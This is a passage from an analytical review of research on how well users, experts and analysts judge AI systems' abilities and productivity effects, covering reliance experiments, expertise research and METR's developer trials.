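A more recent experiment used a generative tool rather than one that predicts numbers. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The researchers controlled the results so that each person saw one, three or five failures. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

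| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Break-even success rate for that bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

More errors led to lower bids, but the bids fell surprisingly little. Someone who cared only about the average payoff and took the observed success rate at face value would have bid 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by six. People who had seen a tool succeed nine times out of ten bid as if it would succeed only slightly more than half the time. Their low bids need not reflect bias. They had to write the prompts themselves, which takes effort and may go wrong, they may have disliked the risk of losing money, and ten attempts is a small sample to set against whatever they already believed about AI. Still, they clearly did not bid as if the tool's one failure would never happen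 again.

Among people who saw any errors in these experiments, the lowest error rate was 10%, and Anthis et al. and Yin et al. also gave people a summary of the results. In ordinary use, by contrast, someone can run 50 sessions, with no summary, and never see a serious fault that occurs in 1% of sessions. The prediction that users neglect such faults still rests mainly on arithmetic and evidence from gambles.

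### From tasks people have tried to tasks they haven't

Users form opinions about an AI system's ability to do many tasks they have never given it. Someone who has asked a chatbot to draft 20 letters also has an opinion about whether it can read a contract, based on a guess about how its abilities fit together. Such guesses often work for people, because someone who can do calculus can nearly always add, but AI abilities are less even. A language model could pass an exam in business operations and fail to count the letter "r" in "strawberry".

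People seem to underestimate this unevenness. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. The workers then estimated their own score and that of either an AI system or another person. Without feedback, they expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. Feedback after each set corrected most of the overestimate within about six sets. But after 16 sets, people still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above human partners chosen to match them.

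Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, work out what such misjudgements do to performance in use. Let *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) be 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. A benchmark fixes in advance the share *p*(*x*) of each question, so the model's score is

Σ *p*(*x*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

In ordinary use, people decide which questions to give the model. If *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of use that goes to question *x*, performance is

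Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

The difference is that *h* depends on the model. People see a few of its answers, form beliefs about what else it can do, and use it where they expect it to succeed. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalisation function" for how people infer from an answer they have seen how the model will do on another question. So a model can do badly in use either because it knows too little or because people misjudge what it knows.

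In their example, one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question, so it can't do worse on any fixed test. But a user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first is only good for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then asks the first model only arithmetic questions, and the second equal numbers of all three kinds, the first will always be right and the second will be right two-thirds of the time.

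Whether that user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The weaker model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and the stronger gives 200 right and 100 wrong. The stronger model is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, which is certainly true of medical doses but probably not of brainstorming.

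To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Mistakes seemed to affect them more than successes. A small language model that the researchers trained on these judgements predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

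Other evidence also suggests that people do not generalise from everything they see. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more kinds of things, but did not reliably think it was more intelligent.

Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models from 2023 and earlier. Their score, from 0 to 1, is higher when the predicted belief is strong for right answers and weak for wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they would for a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model,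 scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that the larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

This is weaker evidence against capable models than it sounds. The top and bottom scores differ by only 0.013. Because the score weights mistakes so heavily, it mostly measures how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. For every model, people put the chance of a correct answer to those questions above 60%. Making fewer mistakes also barely improves GPT-4's score, so a cautious user could come to less harm with GPT-4 than with Alpaca even though each GPT-4 mistake was slightly more surprising. The finding that people were poor at anticipating every model's mistakes is more robust.

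### Judging AI by what people find difficult

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people make these misjudgements because they expect problems that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. The study tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard. Participants who predicted its answers still expected it to do worse on those problems. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of another group who predicted a human's answers, whereas accurate expectations would barely have fallen at all.

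This habit also affects what people learn from each result. Someone who fails an easy mathematics problem is probably bad at mathematics, and someone who solves a very hard one is probably good at it. People applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT, lowering their estimate of its ability most when it failed easy problems and raising it most when it solved hard ones. This can lead them to underestimate or overestimate AI. A user who sees a chatbot get a child's question wrong may assume it can't do work that it does well. An analyst who reads that a model has solved a hard mathematics problem may assume it can handle routine office work.

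Dreyfuss and Raux also examined whether longer experience corrects this. In another experiment, participants assigned each of 60 tasks to either a human or an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard tasks, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on easy tasks and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy tasks and the AI for the hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and answered like a human, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

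Some of this is sampling error. A participant who split the 30 easy tasks evenly would have seen 15 human results and 15 AI results, and with samples that small, the AI has roughly a 30% chance of doing at least as well as the humans. But both groups faced the same odds, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a friendly conversational manner, which most chatbots have, makes it harder for users to learn where AI is weak.

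The same researchers ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed about 900 current or expectant parents real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but only some of the misunderstandings were ones a person might have made. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is an understandable error, while a recommendation for baby food is a bizarre one. Of the parents who saw understandable errors, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre ones. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot. Most of its answers were very useful, so the parents who gave up on it probably missed good advice.

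Anthis and colleagues expected a similar result with their diagrams but did not find one. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and people who had seen it fail on complicated ones bid 25 cents. That difference could easily be chance, but the experiment can't rule out a real gap of about three cents, half as large as the effect of seeing five failures rather than one. In a questionnaire, however, people who had seen failures on simple diagrams lowered their general expectations of AI more than the others did.

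The two experiments' results may also differ because the errors in one were stranger. A simple diagram has three boxes and a complicated one has seven, so a tool that fails on the simple ones is odd but easy to understand. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept errors a human wouldn't make if they can see the pattern, as they do with calculators, which are very good at arithmetic but can't do anything else. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice about baby food can't tell from that error what will go wrong next.

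Experience with AI does not necessarily help people predict what it will do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices involving risk, patience and generosity, then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's, and individuals tended to predict that it would choose as they had. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted better. The choices had no right answer, so experience might still help people judge what AI can do, especially on tasks where they can see the result.

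The models in most of these experiments are now old. Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5 for their mathematics problems, and the strongest model Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4, so their figures are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model surprises its users. Newer models fail at fewer things, and their mistakes might be either more or less like human mistakes. The findings about people are more likely to hold for newer models. The participants who judged pairs of questions for Vafa and colleagues did not know which model they were judging, and He and colleagues point out that people projected their own choices onto GPT-4o regardless of what it chose.

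## When does experience make practitioners accurate, and when only confident?

The people in these experiments used AI for minutes or hours. Someone who has worked with it every day for a year might judge it better. Researchers have spent decades studying whether experience improves the judgment of doctors, psychologists, nurses and forecasters, and have found that its effect varies widely between professions, and even between tasks within one profession.

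### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every case (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*).

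*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the much larger literature that followed. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than professional judgement, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. By Kahneman and Klein's count, 63 of the 136 studies favoured the formula, eight favoured the professional and 65 showed no difference, so professionals at least matched the formula in slightly more than half of the studies.

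One reason experienced practitioners make mistakes is that they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that weighed the test's 11 scales the way that clinician did. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

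Suppose a clinician follows a rule whose results correlate 0.5 with the truth, but tiredness and mood add random noise, so the clinician's judgements correlate only 0.8 with the rule. If the noise is unrelated to the patients, the judgements will correlate 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, with the truth. The formula applies the same rule without the noise, so its correlation with the truth stays at 0.5.

A user who decides by feel which jobs to give an AI agent is in the clinicians' position, and so is an analyst who reads forty papers and forms an overall impression. The evidence favours anyone, user or analyst, who writes down results and combines them by a fixed rule. Fixed rules still have limits with AI, because a formula needs a body of similar cases and, as Kahneman and Klein point out, conditions that are unlikely to change and make it obsolete, so one fitted to last year's models may fail this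 year.

### Doctors judging themselves

Meehl's clinicians were judging other people. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies of how well doctors and similar professionals judged themselves. The studies included 20 comparisons between self-assessments and an outside measure, such as an examination or an observed procedure. Seven showed a positive relationship, and the other 13 showed little relationship, none or an inverse one.

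In one of the studies, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in giving knee injections and then injected a model of a knee. The more confident people did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.25). In another, primary-care doctors who thought they were especially good at noticing patients' hidden emotions were less accurate at diagnosing distress than their colleagues. Davis and colleagues count that study among the seven positive ones, so their count may overstate how well doctors judge themselves. Poor self-assessment seemed no less common with more training or experience, and several studies found it was worst among the least skilled.

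The evidence is not strong, though. The studies were mostly small, they measured very different things, and only one reported that the outside assessors did not know the doctors' self-ratings. Small studies often miss real relationships. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of students in several fields, which found an average correlation of 0.39 between self-assessment and outside assessment. One study in the review had 22 doctors. If the true correlation for doctors were also 0.39, a study of that size would have only about a 43% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. Some of the 13 comparisons that found little or no relationship may therefore have missed a modest one because they included too few doctors.

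Rating a tool differs from rating one's own skill, but people who say how much AI helps them are also assessing themselves, because they have to guess how well they would have done without it. In controlled trials, some users have overestimated how much AI helped them.

### Why weather forecasters do better

Weather forecasters are the usual example of a well-calibrated profession. In a 1977 study, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when US government forecasters gave a percentage chance of rain, it rained close to that percentage of the time.

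Weather forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning from experience. They give a probability of rain, find out within a day or so whether it rained, and do this hundreds of times a year. Their forecasts don't affect the rain. Forecasts are less accurate where the conditions for learning are worse. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters predict temperature and ordinary rain better than hail.

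A forecast can be well calibrated and still not be useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who said "30%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Similarly, an AI user may know that about 60% of an agent's attempts succeed but have no idea which ones.

### Regularity and feedback

Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition works, such as fire commanders who size up a burning building in seconds. They expected to disagree about most things but ended up agreeing about when to trust an expert's intuition.

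They start from a definition by the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation reminds the expert of something they have learned. This works only in a regular environment, where the available cues predict what will happen. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn the cues. Buildings about to collapse probably give signs of it, and a commander who has fought many fires can learn them. The public has no such signs for predicting a share price, since traders would already have acted on them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

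Confidence is a poor guide to whether those conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure after each interview that he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless. He knew this but still felt certain about each new candidate, and later called the effect the illusion of validity.

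In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between. Nearly everyone he suspected fell ill, because he was spreading the disease himself.

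### How daily AI use measures up

An environment can be regular in Kahneman and Klein's sense even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker is regular because good play improves the odds, even though good players lose many hands. An AI agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can still be worth learning about, if it is more likely to fail on some kinds of task and a user can learn to recognise them.

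A bigger problem is that the limits of AI systems keep changing, as Saßmannshausen and Wagener observe in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*. This matters more for users who collect evidence slowly. If an agent succeeds at about half of the tasks of a certain kind, a user needs around 100 attempts to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. A programmer who gives it five such tasks a day reaches 100 in four working weeks, but a lawyer who gives it one contract a week needs almost two years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model more than once.

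Some lessons, such as checking quotations against the original, still apply when the model changes, but users also keep following lessons that no longer hold. A user who learned in 2024 never to trust a chatbot with arithmetic may go on avoiding it for years.

Feedback varies even more from one kind of work to another. Programmers who use automatic tests get feedback almost as good as a forecaster's, but the tests only check what somebody thought to test. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program, 20 of them are faulty, and the tests catch 16. The programmer gets excellent feedback about those 16. The other four pass, and they may surface months later, when nobody remembers who or what wrote them. The programmer may therefore become very good at judging whether an agent's code will pass the tests, but remain poor at judging whether it will be secure or easy to maintain.

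Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are expert at some of their tasks and not others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, can be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse with signs of fraud. Kahneman worries that success at one task gives people confidence in the other. Klein has found that engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, tend to refuse questions outside their field. It is hard to say which description better fits programmers who use AI, because they get clear feedback on part of the work, but someone else often suffers for their mistakes in the rest.

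Outside programming, many users get very little feedback. Someone who has a letter translated into a language they cannot read may never hear that it was rude. An employer who lets AI reject job applicants sees how the accepted applicants perform, but never how the rejected ones would have performed. These users are like the participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues who never learned the right answers. Long experience of this kind would make them much more confident but only slightly more knowledgeable.

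AI users can also make their own expectations come true, as the physician did, and then take the result as evidence that they were right. A sceptic types one vague line, gets a poor answer and stops, while an enthusiast tries six times, rewrites the result by hand and remembers it as the AI's work.

Heavy users' judgments of AI deserve the most trust when the users have recently done many similar tasks with it and checked the results against something other than their own impressions. Long experience with AI in general counts for much less.

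### What practitioners know and reports leave out

Practitioners can also know things that nobody has written down. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses could not explain how, so the researchers took them through particular cases in detail and drew out a list of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the signs, and the researchers turned them into a training programme.

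An outsider who had read everything published on infection would have known less than these nurses, and might have read some signs backwards. Heavy AI users may similarly know, for example, how an agent's account of its own work changes when it gets stuck. Analysts are unlikely to find that in a table of test scores. They can learn it by asking a user to go through last week's failures one by one, because a user asked what AI can do will give only a general opinion.

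The nurses' hunches are credible because blood tests later confirmed them. A programmer could test their own feel for an agent the same way, by writing down before each run how likely it is to succeed and comparing those estimates with the results. Without such a check, an expert's reputation often depends on colleagues' opinions. Kahneman and Klein concede that researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts this way, and that an experienced clinician can be better than a novice and still worse than a simple formula.

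### Expertise without practice

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that even if some knowledge exists only among practitioners, an analyst could still pick it up by spending time with them. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with practitioners.

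Collins had spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and he tested the idea on himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven technical questions, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and two thought Collins's were.

That is an impressive result for someone who had never built a detector, but the test covered one man and seven questions, and it measured whether he could talk like a physicist, not whether he could predict which detector would work. A person who learns from practitioners' talk will also learn their shared mistakes, and will have no results of their own to check them against.

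Collins and Evans argue that reading a field's papers is not enough to gain expertise in it, because papers leave out much of what practitioners tell each other, including which published results nobody believes. By this standard, an analyst who only reads about AI has neither kind of expertise, while one who spends months watching programmers work with agents and asking about each failure could acquire a good deal of expertise. But in AI, unlike in gravitational-wave physics, what practitioners say may describe a model that is no longer in use.

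### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that confidence in a technology does not simply rise as people get closer to it. He found a more complicated pattern in his history of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), and returned to it in a later chapter, *The Certainty Trough* (1998).

The certainty trough is the dip in the middle of a graph that plots doubt about a technology against distance from the making of it. Doubt is high among the people who produce the knowledge, since they know how many assumptions went into it. It falls among people who use the technology or are loyal to the programme but do not produce the evidence for it. It rises again among outsiders who are alienated from the programme or committed to a rival one.

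Nobody could test how close to a target missiles would land under the conditions of a nuclear war. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, favoured bombers and was one of the loudest doubters of the missiles. A blog post on MacKenzie's work, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the graph's horizontal axis combines more than one variable. Goldwater was far from the guidance laboratories, but he also had a political reason to doubt the missiles, and distance alone might not have made him doubt them. This objection seems right, and it means that the right-hand side of the trough describes opponents better than it describes people who merely know little.

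Climate science offers some evidence that experience can make practitioners less confident in their tools. "The more you know about models, the less you trust them," the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told the Christian Science Monitor for *Behind the climate hype*. She still relies on models because researchers keep checking them against observations.

Myanna Lahsen's 2005 study of climate modelling, *Seductive Simulations?*, challenges the idea that the people who build a model are its best judges. Lahsen, an anthropologist, observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She found it hard to separate builders from users, because different groups build different parts of a climate model, and a modeller who builds one part is a user of the rest. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at seeing their models' faults.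 The modellers had spent years on the models and their careers depended on them, while some users worked daily with observations of the real atmosphere and noticed where the models went wrong.

Complexity may add to the problem. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) cites an argument by Lenhard and Winsberg that climate scientists cannot work out how much each part of a model contributes to its successes and failures. If they are right, people who build a system do not necessarily understand why it fails.

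### Where users, developers and analysts might fall

The trough is easy to apply to AI, but nobody seems to have tested it there. Heavy users would naturally fall in the middle, because they depend on the tools, often enjoy them, and don't see how developers trained the models or most of the failures that developers found before release.

AI developers fit the left-hand side of the trough badly. They do know about failures that the public never sees. But Lahsen's objections apply to them at least as strongly as to climate modellers, because large teams build each model, no one can trace most of its abilities to particular parts, and many of the people who build it also use it all day and own shares in the company. The survey by Sacher and colleagues is also weak evidence against the trough. Anthropic's staff were far more likely than the public to expect a Nobel-level discovery by AI within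 a few years, so closeness to the technology does not seem to have made them doubtful. The evidence is weak because the question was about the future and many of the staff do not build models.

Analysts could vary widely. Those with a stake in a rival approach, or a reputation built on criticising AI, resemble the supporters of bombers. Others have no such stake and are no more sceptical of AI than its users are.

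How much a person doubts a piece of evidence also depends on how much they know about how it was produced. The makers of a benchmark know which questions have wrong answers in the answer key and how much the score moves when someone changes the software around the model. An analyst who takes the final score from a table sees none of this and can trust the score too much, just as a heavy user can trust the tool too much. When the two argue about AI, each may see the weaknesses in the other's evidence but miss those in their own.

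## Do users know how much AI helps them?

Users who say how much time AI saved them are guessing how long the work would have taken without it. Someone who has fixed a bug with AI can't find out by fixing it again without AI, because they already know the solution. In 2025 the testing organisation METR ran a randomised trial that could check such guesses against a measured result.

### METR's 2025 trial

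Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read and help to write). On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

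The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. METR then asked them how much AI had changed their speed. It had also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source of the estimate | Change in task time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
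| Developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% more) |

The developers believed afterwards that AI had sped them up by an amount that would cut a task taking two hours without AI to 96 minutes. The measured effect would have lengthened the same task to 143 minutes.

The interval only just excludes zero, so the true slowdown may have been very small. The evidence that the developers misjudged the effect is stronger. Even at the low end of the interval, tasks took 2% longer with AI, which is 22 percentage points from what the developers believed.

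The outside experts were further off than the developers, although METR had described the trial to them in detail and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The experts may have relied on earlier trials. In one of these, programmers with an AI assistant finished 56% faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server that passed tests they could see. The developers had worked on their projects for years and at least knew how little those projects resembled that exercise. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies and probably used AI every day, so the economists are a better example of outside analysts, and they did no better.

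### Why the developers did not notice

The developers were wrong about how much difference AI made, but not about how long they had worked. The measured slowdown comes from the times they reported for each task. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

No developer had enough data to measure AI's effect on their own speed. Each finished about 15 tasks, a sixteenth of the total, and an interval based on a sixteenth of the data is about four times as wide. Centered on the same average effect, one developer's interval would run from roughly 36% less time with AI to more than twice as much. (Like METR's, this calculation uses logarithms of the times.) One participant asked METR for a separate estimate and got a range from 40% faster to 200% slower. Quick feedback is one of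 Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. Programmers get it on whether their code works, but they get almost none on whether AI made them faster.

But noise alone would have produced errors in both directions, and on average the developers clearly overestimated how much AI helped them. After weeks of work in the trial, their estimate was still close to the forecast they had made before it. One explanation is that AI made the work feel easier, as some of them reported.

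METR labelled 74 screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced. They also spent somewhat more time idle. One participant later admitted that, mostly outside the trial, they tended to open social media while a prompt ran and stay there long after it had finished. Someone who does this may remember how fast the AI was and not count the break.

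### Objections to the trial

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and more practised users might have saved time. But METR found a similar slowdown among the developers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These comparisons are weak evidence because they divide a group of only 16 people, and METR warns against relying on any one of them.

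Paying developers $150 an hour gave them no reason to hurry, but that was equally true on tasks without AI. A more serious problem is that AI may have changed the work itself. Developers wrote 47% more code, relative to the forecast length of the tasks, when they could use AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who compared ten of the developers, estimated that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task with AI as without it. The extra lines could have been useful tests and documentation, which would be some return for the extra time, or padding that only gave developers more to read. But METR saw no obvious difference in quality, and the developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, so it is doubtful that expanded tasks explain the slowdown.

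Some participants also kept tasks out of the trial. One did not want to risk having to do important or daunting work without AI, and found large, open-ended jobs hard to describe in advance. AI might have saved more time on those jobs.

The most important objection, which METR also raised, is that the result may not apply to other developers and projects. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, which aims to reproduce most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. Someone who already knows such a program well has less to gain from an assistant than someone starting a new one. METR considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of access to knowledge that nobody had written down. Several of these would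 not apply to a beginner or a small project. The trial also estimated only an average effect, so AI may well have saved time on some of the tasks.

The trial is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool makes them faster. But we can learn little from it about how much today's tools help, because the developers used models from early 2025.

### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

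METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR had to stop measuring the effect this way because too many developers were unwilling to work without AI.

The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

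People have misreported these figures in both directions. METR called the returning developers' result "a speedup of -18%", an easily misunderstood phrase meaning that tasks took 18% less time. The first trial had found that they took 19% more. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, nevertheless describes the result as "essentially unchanged", which would be true only if −18% were a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, responded to posts that made the opposite mistake and presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, although METR had warned that its data were too unreliable to support that number.

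The main problem was selection. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to have tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

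Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If she leaves three of those four out of the trial, the remaining seven tasks take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, so the measured saving is only 7%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Poor timekeeping is harder to allow for because it could push the estimate either way. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, found it difficult to say how long a task had taken.

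METR concludes that the figures are probably too low and that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to account for the missing tasks and developers by giving them half the weight and assuming they resembled the cases where AI helped most. This raises the estimated speed-up to about 20%, but the author deliberately tilted that figure upwards and does not offer it as a best guess.

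All of this assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. Developers who refuse to work without AI clearly value it, but that may be because it saves them effort rather than time. Most participants in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, even though AI had slowed them down on average, so the refusals are weaker evidence of a speed gain than they seem. But a developer is unlikely to be mistaken about a job taking two hours instead of 20, and if even a few such jobs were real, the published estimates missed large time savings.

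### Estimating the gain from transcripts

Developers would not work without AI, so METR looked for a way to measure the gain that did not require them to. Amy Deng of METR collected 5,305 transcripts from seven technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work. Deng divided this estimate by the time the staff member had spent, and found time savings factors ranging from about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another.

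METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. People use an agent where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out the rest of their work. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, a factor of 2.5. The model's estimates were also mostly higher than the staff's own for a sample of 34 transcripts. The method probably undercounts the time people spend, too, because it adds up only the ten-minute periods in which they typed something. Half an hour spent reading the agent's code may not count at all.

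The person with the factor of 13 usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others rarely had more than one. The 2025 trial was not well suited to measuring the benefit of working on several tasks at once. But the tasks someone adds because an agent is free may be the least important.

Deng also asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days. All their answers were lower than the factor she had calculated for them, whereas in 2025 the users' estimates had been higher than the outside measurement. However, the staff she asked worked at METR and knew about the 2025 result.

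### Why speed gains exceed value gains

Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up a task can overstate how much more useful work a person does, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing changes to a program. Without AI, each document and each change takes an hour, so she produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a program change but doesn't speed up documents. She still divides her day equally, so she now produces four documents and eight changes.

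Without AI, that day's work would have taken 12 hours, so she can truthfully say she is working 1.5 times as fast. But she has not produced 1.5 times the value, because the extra work is all of one kind and she needs both kinds. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times changes, it has risen from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or about 1.41 times. If AI instead makes the changes five times as fast, cutting each from five hours to one, she works 3 times as fast and produces about 2.2 times the value.

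The difference can be much larger when people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, like Karpathy's single-use apps. Suppose a researcher does seven hours of ordinary work and spends one hour with an agent building a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The day's output would have taken 27 hours without AI, a speed gain of about 3.4 times. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work, the researcher has produced nine hours' worth of value in eight, a gain in value of one eighth.

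METR's staff use the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people rarely did before AI made them easy. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) argues that if someone hardly ever did a job before then, it was probably never worth much to them. This argument is weaker for someone who wanted an app but lacked the skill to build one. The app may have been worth quite a lot to them, but not enough to justify the effort of learning to program.

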